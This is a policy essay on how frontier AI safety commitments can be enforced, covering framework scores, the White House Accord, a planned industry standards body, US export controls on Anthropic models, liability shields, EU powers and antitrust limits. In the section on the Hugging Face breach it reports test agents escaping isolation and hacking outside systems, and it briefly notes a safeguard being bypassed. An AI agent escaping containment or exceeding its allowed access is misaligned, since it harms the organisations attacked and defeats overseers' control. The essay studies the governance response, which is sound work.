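*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, the quotations supporting that score and a suggested improvement. It then combined the scores into a weighted total.

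The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. The gap between such a company and the median was largest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

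These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The study checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgment. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a research group. They built their criteria on an earlier proposal by one of them, so another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

For staged compliance, the wording of the commitments matters more than the totals. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision.

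Suppose a test shows that a model could help people make biological weapons, and the developer's protection against theft is not ready. If the developer has committed in its framework to stop work until the protection is in place, an outsider with the facts can tell whether it did so. But if the framework says only that the developer may consider a pause, the developer can release the model the next day without breaking any rule, and an assessor would have no breach to report, however good their access.

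Governments have attached some legal consequences to these documents. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

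Each developer writes its own framework, so it can also avoid a breach by changing the rule first. The study found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear justification.

### What happens when a rival moves first

Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This seems reasonable for a single release, since a model that adds nothing to existing dangers does little harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that the practice could let standards slip across the whole industry over time.

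Suppose that three developers each promise that a new model will add no more than 10% to the risk from models already on the market. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 110, the next from 110 to 121, and so on. After each developer has released three models, the risk is about 236, although all three have kept their promise.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. The score of 34% predates this change.

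Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, its rivals carry on, and the companies with the weakest safeguards may end up setting the pace of development. This is a serious argument, because when two developers are evenly matched and one pauses for six months, customers can buy from the other, and the danger from the other's models remains.

However, the exception applies in a close race, when a pause is hardest to get. No developer then has a significant lead, so if they all adopted Anthropic's rule, none would pause, even if they would all rather pause together than continue. The clothing brands in Bangladesh solved a similar problem with a contract that bound them all.

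Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want something like this. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their support does not oblige any of them to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called dire predictions about AI irresponsible.

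### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
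2. **An internal team** checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". As the National Law Review points out, it is not legally binding, it has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Companies do not have to publish the audits. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

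Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring would miss an agent breaking into outside systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which asks management to fix the monitoring by June. If management misses that date, the committee can set another. Customers, insurers and the government may never hear about it.

#### The dates announced in December

On 3 December 2026, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates (CNA, 2026, citing a White House statement).

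| Date | What each company is to have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim to" do this) |

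The dates are an improvement, because outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Because the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, their first reviews may establish only that the right people and documents exist. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

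The accord sets dates but states no consequence for missing them. In the earlier model of a firm that stalls, r, the value of what the firm would lose, is therefore close to zero under the accord alone. A company might still comply to protect its reputation or to prevent legislation. The accord suggests that turning its steps into law over time may make sense. However, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" earlier that September, so the companies had little reason to expect a federal law soon.

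The accord may still have had some effect. When OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors in November, it cited its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI had already promised after the July breach to give evaluators more access, so it might have signed similar agreements anyway.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

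In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA to test the most advanced models before release. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

Hassabis proposed two phases for the whole industry. Developers would first voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, making exclusion from the American market the final sanction. Hassabis set no date for the compulsory phase, though he thought it could come quickly.

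#### Why the companies wanted a standards body

The proposal came about a month after the US government forced two models offline with no such procedure. In June, researchers at Amazon got around a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The commerce secretary then placed that model and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious and showed that less capable rival models could do the same things. It still had to disable both models worldwide overnight and restored access only after two weeks of negotiation.

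Under Hassabis's plan, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before release and then handled flaws found later through an agreed repair process. The government could still have ignored that process and imposed export controls.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal. Amodei agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, raised the main objection. He argued that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

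#### The version without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning the body without government oversight, The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes the stall to public opposition from Huang and from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

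According to the same summary, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

Accreditation would partly address the complaint that the White House Accord does not define an auditor. Common rules for carrying out old promises could replace some of the vague language in company frameworks.

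The authority's power to enforce any of this is much less certain. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that its enforcement powers had not been set out. Without a government behind it, the authority cannot bar a model from the American market, the final sanction in Hassabis's plan. It might be able to expel a member, but with only three members, it would lose a lot by expelling one of its founders.

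The working group had also not decided who could join or whether the authority would run its own tests, which might duplicate those of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose files anyone can download. The authority could not use the threat of exclusion against a developer that had not joined.

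Smaller companies worry instead that the authority will have too much power over them. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His company competes with them and had the lowest score in the study of frameworks, so he has an interest in weaker rules. The concern is still reasonable, since a $10 million test is a minor expense for Google but might be more than a small developer can afford.

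The authority had not launched when these reports appeared in late September 2026. The companies hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and they were still discussing candidates for chief executive.

### The commitments compared

In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, as did ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

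| | Company frameworks | White House Accord | Paris call | Planned Standards Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed standard | No, each company can rewrite its own | Four general layers; minimum standards due in January 2027 | General duties, with common technical standards to follow | Planned |
| Outside check | Varies, often vague | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | Some independent testing | Support for outside tests and accreditation of auditors |
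| Dated stages | Rarely; safeguards depend on what a model can do | Yes, two dates | None reported | None reported |
| Interim sanction | None from outside | None | None reported | Not set out |
| Exclusion | None | None | None reported | Not set out |
| Decision-maker other than the firm | No private one, though regulators have some powers | No, a committee of the company's own board | None reported | Possibly the authority |

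The Bangladesh programme has a provision in every row, although its interim sanction is weak. The AI commitments are strongest on the outside check, which has improved quickly since the summer. They include almost nothing on sanctions and exclusion.

Frameworks lack dates partly because they set out what a developer must do if a future model turns out to be dangerous, and nobody knows when that will happen. A factory's missing fire alarm is already a hazard, so an inspector can set a deadline for fixing it. A developer could, however, promise to fix a failed safeguard within a set number of days of finding it.

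### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents running on the models got out, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

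No one had told the agents to do this, but the breach is still a fair test of the commitments. Safety frameworks are meant to guarantee precautions such as isolating a dangerous model and noticing when it escapes.

#### What OpenAI did

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly. It also notified the affected organisations.

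Some of OpenAI's decisions were costly. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. It later decided not to release its next Astra model because an agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported. Delaying a release costs a developer sales, much as an interim sanction would, but OpenAI chose these measures itself and could end them whenever it was satisfied.

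#### What private organisations did

The outside researchers who investigated the breach had no power to impose a penalty.

It is hard to name a private body that did. The White House Accord and the Paris call did not exist yet. OpenAI co-founded the industry's existing safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. It could keep selling its models without its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for risk management. Customers and suppliers were free to leave, but they had no agreement to leave together and no common test for when to do so.

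#### What public authorities did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November, about four months after the breach. On the same day, OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors.

The lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers the community at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

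OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it (full statement in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which supports the case for industry-wide rules but does not settle whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

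The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. The state may argue for a much higher count, for example by treating each misleading statement to each customer as a violation.

The other remedies could cost OpenAI far more. The state wants the company to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. It also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the state wins, the order could give OpenAI a fixed standard and an outside decision-maker, both of which its own framework lacks.

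The lawsuit also gives voluntary promises some legal weight. According to CBS News, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, a company that advertises its safety commitments and then breaks them could be liable for deception. This would make existing promises more credible, but it might also lead company lawyers to make future ones vaguer.

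Australia has gone further towards general rules. OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government health website, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November the government announced plans for a law covering every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Australian law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published neither a draft law nor a start date.

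Both governments depend on developers to report their own failures, and California's use of OpenAI's figure of 80 incidents may make other companies more reluctant to count theirs. The Australian review recommended exploring legal protections for those who report incidents and near misses. Such protections would need limits, or a developer could keep repeating a mistake by admitting it each time. Google's treatment of Entrust suggests one limit. Google tolerated Entrust's published mistakes for years, but not its continued failure to learn from them.

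## Who could exclude an AI developer, and what it would lose

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers and develop competing ones. If any private company could exclude an AI developer the way Google excluded Symantec, it is probably one of these three. But they would lose far more by cutting off Anthropic than Google lost by removing Symantec.

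### Cloud and chip suppliers

A developer needs computing power to train its next model and to run the ones it already sells. A cloud company that withdrew this computing power could therefore stop much of the developer's current income as well as its research.

Cloud companies also control part of the sales. Anthropic published its finances in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing for its stock market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud companies, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Total revenue was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came this way. A cloud company could stop offering Anthropic's models to new customers long before it withdrew any computing power.

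Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Before the listing, reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make Amazon's stake of roughly 9% worth $135 billion to $180 billion. If Amazon cut off Anthropic and this halved Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $70 billion to $90 billion on the stake, plus roughly $11 billion a year in cloud sales. The stake already contributes noticeably to Amazon's profits, with $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains booked in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

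A large investor also has a reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy its investment, and it can press for changes privately. But these suppliers are rivals as well as investors. NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals?* reports a warning in the filing that they could restrict Anthropic's computing power or raise its price. So a cloud company might keep supplying a developer that broke the rules because it wants to protect its investment, or it might cut off a compliant developer to help its own models.

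Cloud companies have excluded customers before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice and then stopped hosting it because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, so its case is weak evidence of how Amazon would treat a company in which it has invested billions.

After Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The government shut the model down the next day. A supplier that doesn't want to exclude a developer itself may still give the government the evidence to do so.

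Cloud companies could exclude only developers that rent computing power. Google runs its own data centres and designs its own AI chips, so no cloud company could exclude it.

A refusal to sell by chip makers such as Nvidia would affect a developer only slowly. The chips already delivered would keep working, so the developer could still run its current models but would gradually fall behind in training new ones. Refusing one buyer might cost Nvidia little if others were waiting for the same chips. The clearest examples of such refusals come from government orders. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the US Commerce Department has fairly regularly used private letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular firms in China.

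### Business customers

Anthropic must pay for its computing power for years, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A sudden loss of customers would therefore hurt it badly.

Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 of them spend $10 million or more. That is about as many as the clothing brands in the Bangladesh programme, so an agreement among the largest customers would be small enough to manage. Together, these 250 spend at least $2.5 billion a year, or about 5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. Their share is probably much higher, since some must spend far more than $10 million.

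A customer would probably lose much less by leaving than Amazon would, because it could choose among several other developers. A bank that has built its fraud checks around Claude, for example, would still have to test another model and rewrite some of its software.

The harder problem is that customers may not want a stricter developer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admits this has "real costs for us with customers". When the government suspended the model, one customer went to court to get it back. Clothing brands joined the Bangladesh programme after a disaster and years of campaigns had embarrassed them over unsafe factories. AI customers do not yet face similar pressure over which developer they choose.

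### Government buyers

A government can refuse to buy from a developer and discourage its contractors from buying from it. In February 2026, the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Government purchasing power therefore supports a safety standard only if the officials who control purchasing want the standard enforced.

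Excluding a leading developer can also leave a government without a product it needs. Four months after the designation, the US government approved another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

### Insurers

Insurers probably have less to lose by excluding a developer than any other possible gatekeeper. An insurer that refuses cover loses only a premium, and it may avoid an enormous claim.

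Insurers have withdrawn from whole industries before. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Insurers may be starting to withdraw from AI too. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

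However, an insurer that withdraws from a whole industry gives no firm a reason to be careful, because careful firms lose their cover too. To reward safety, an insurer has to be able to tell safe firms from unsafe ones. The nuclear insurer that required INPO's evaluation reports could do this, and an AI insurer would need access to similar reports on developers.

The largest developers might also manage without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Losing cover would matter more to a smaller developer, or to a hospital that could not insure its use of an uncertified model.

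### An industry body

An industry body such as the planned Standards Authority can withhold membership and any certificate it issues. Hassabis, whose proposal inspired the Authority, expects developers to value being tested because it shows that they matter, and TechCentral quotes him calling this "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". But the best-known developers need that prestige least, and expelling one of them would damage the body's own prestige. To impose a stronger sanction, the body would need support from one of the gatekeepers described above or from the law.

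### How the US government shut down Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can exclude a developer's product.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the flaw |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company |
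| 12 June, about 5:20 p.m. | Anthropic received an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government withdrew the order |

The times of the ultimatum and the loss of access come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

#### Who ordered it, and on what basis

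Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

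Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

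Both grounds were weak. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The customer that sued, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the department's authority, but the government withdrew the order within three weeks.

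Officials and Anthropic disagree about what led to the directive. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate (The Decoder, 2026).

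The process had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. The first exemption covered only Mythos 5 and applied only to organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order four days later, after a review of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

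#### Why a strong threat may still be a poor incentive

The suspension made the threat of exclusion very believable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI also made significant changes before releasing its Sol model, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The suspension may have made developers more willing to cooperate with the government, though they had other reasons to do so.

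However, such a threat may give a developer little reason to comply, like an audit with many false alarms. Suppose a developer thinks the government is 40% likely to suspend its model if it neglects its safeguards and 30% likely if it maintains them. Good safeguards reduce the risk by only 10 percentage points, so the developer may gain more from staying on good terms with officials. Anthropic had let the government and outside testers examine Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, but that did not protect it. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use the same tool against any company that "becomes inconvenient".

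The short suspension also did limited financial damage. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and it made its first operating profit in the same quarter.

### Liability protection that a private body can revoke

Governments can give a private scheme some of their power without making it compulsory. In 2025, the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that a government commission license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer could not be sued in tort (the law of compensation for harm) when someone else misused its models. If a hacker used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the hacker but not the developer.

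The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body would audit each developer once a year and could revoke the protection of any that failed to meet the standard. A developer could leave at any time and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

This threat is stronger the more likely developers think they are to lose such lawsuits. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $20 billion for misuse of its models, an expected cost of $200 million a year. In the earlier model of a firm that stalls, with an 80% chance of exclusion, a grace period of two years and a discount factor of 0.9, the developer would be justified in spending up to about $130 million a year on compliance to avoid losing protection. If courts rarely held developers responsible for what their users did, the protection would be worth much less.

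Ball also wants to deter developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If a private certifier ignored breaches, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection from lawsuits. Ball calls this sanction a blunt instrument. If four of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all four, including those that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate.

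#### Objections

The main objection is that the protection could remove a reason to be careful. A developer that might have to compensate victims has a reason to prevent harms that no standard mentions, but a certified developer would have less reason to look beyond the requirements. Ball answers that courts are a poor source of safety rules for AI, because judges and juries without technical expertise decide a few cases years after the harm, and plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. He also notes that phone companies are not liable for fraud committed over the phone.

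Ball's argument is strongest for ordinary misuse and weakest for catastrophes, where there might be nobody able to compensate the victims. To address this, he suggests that lawmakers could end the full protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage.

Private certifiers might also become too close to their clients. Clark and Hadfield, whose work inspired Ball's proposal, cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about relying on private bodies for oversight. Their version would require companies to choose a licensed regulator, and the government would set the outcomes regulators must achieve. Ball makes participation optional and leaves the standards mostly to the certifiers, so his version depends more on their honesty.

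The proposal would also have given OpenAI little extra reason to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face breach. Ball would keep developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, including a model that escapes during testing. Losing the certificate would therefore not have increased OpenAI's liability for the breach, though it would have exposed the company to lawsuits over misuse by customers.

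### What California enacted instead

California's SB 813 began as a bill much like Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. Before the governor signed it on 9 September 2026, legislators removed the parts that would have let a private body exclude a developer.

| | Ball's proposal | Early version of SB 813 | SB 813 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
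| Who approves the private bodies | A government commission | The attorney general, for three years at a time | The Government Operations Agency |
| What they can do to a developer | Certify it or revoke its certificate | Certify its models or decertify them | Assess its risks |
| Legal benefit to the developer | No tort liability for misuse by others | Courts presume it took reasonable care unless the plaintiff shows otherwise | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide a case |

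The early version's terms come from CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the final ones from the statute itself, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The enacted law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but their fees cannot depend on the results. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. So the law provides for excluding auditors but not developers. It explicitly does not require a developer to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable.

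If a victim sues a developer for carelessness, the developer can still present an audit as evidence that it was careful, so its lawyers may advise it to get one. But this benefit is much less certain than immunity, and no private body can take it away.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an intermediate version of the bill from June. That version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and a higher safety standard. AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it. Legislators later removed the commission too.

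### The EU's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments offered there binding. This process resembles escalation in a private scheme, with withdrawal from the European market as the final step.

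A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $140 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in little more than a day. Losing the European market would hurt a company growing this fast much more than the fine would.

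Private assessors could contribute to these decisions. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel can alert it to serious risks. A private body that found a developer in breach could therefore give its evidence to a regulator with power over a large market. But the Commission would still have to reach its own decision, and it has held this power too briefly to show how willing it is to use it.

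### When rivals exclude a rival

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that no cloud company should supply a developer that had failed their safety tests, and xAI then failed them. xAI could sue the three companies for a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors to cut off a rival from suppliers or customers it needs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that wins such a case can claim three times its losses.

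#### The legal test

American courts condemn some boycotts automatically, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office supply shop without a hearing, though the shop could still buy its supplies elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the automatic rule applied only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that competitors needed.

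A scheme that controlled access to computing power would face greater legal risk. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association refused to approve a company's heater, and its member utilities would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The company claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these claims, if true, described an automatic violation of antitrust law. A cloud company would be doing something very similar if it refused computing power to a developer because a group of the developer's rivals had given it a failing assessment.

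The companies also cannot defend such a scheme simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), where an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A scheme for AI would be easier to defend legally if it excluded developers for failing a specific test than if it tried to slow the whole industry down.

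#### Safeguards

Published criteria, advance notice, a hearing and an independent appeal make it easier to show that a body excluded a developer for safety reasons. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to a broker without telling him why or letting him respond. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange and stressed the lack of fair procedures. But under *Northwest*, the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal. Holding a hearing also would not make an expulsion legal if its real purpose was to suppress a competitor.

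An AI standards body should also keep developers from voting on decisions about their rivals. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members to pack a standards meeting and vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand.

A gatekeeper that acts alone faces much less legal risk. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, Parler claimed that Amazon had conspired with its rival Twitter. A judge found almost no evidence of this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. An AI scheme could publish its findings and let every customer, insurer and cloud company decide for itself. This is the legally safest design, but it gives up the joint duty to exclude. In Bangladesh, the brands had to leave a factory together, which did much to make their threat credible.

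The brands were also customers of the factories, not their competitors. If AI customers agreed to drop an unsafe developer, they would still need legal advice, because they may compete with each other, but their agreement would look less like an attempt to eliminate a rival than one among developers would.

#### The debate in 2026

The industry's plans have already raised suspicions of this kind. Cohere's chief executive has complained about a cartel, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to shape regulation in its own favour. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A joint slowdown would require the kind of agreement among competitors that antitrust lawyers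 worry about.

A law could remove much of this risk by authorising the body and putting a government agency in charge of it, as with FINRA. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Claims Journal. Under either this regulator or the federal agency that Amodei wants, someone other than a competitor would make the final decision.

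### Developers beyond the scheme's reach

An American developer that lost its cloud suppliers, customers and home market would have few good alternatives, though its customers would have more. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which competes with more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks blamed American demands that models get government approval for letting China catch up.

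Hassabis wants his standards to apply to frontier models from every country, but he has not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to tests. The body could threaten to keep them out of the American market, but that would put little pressure on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

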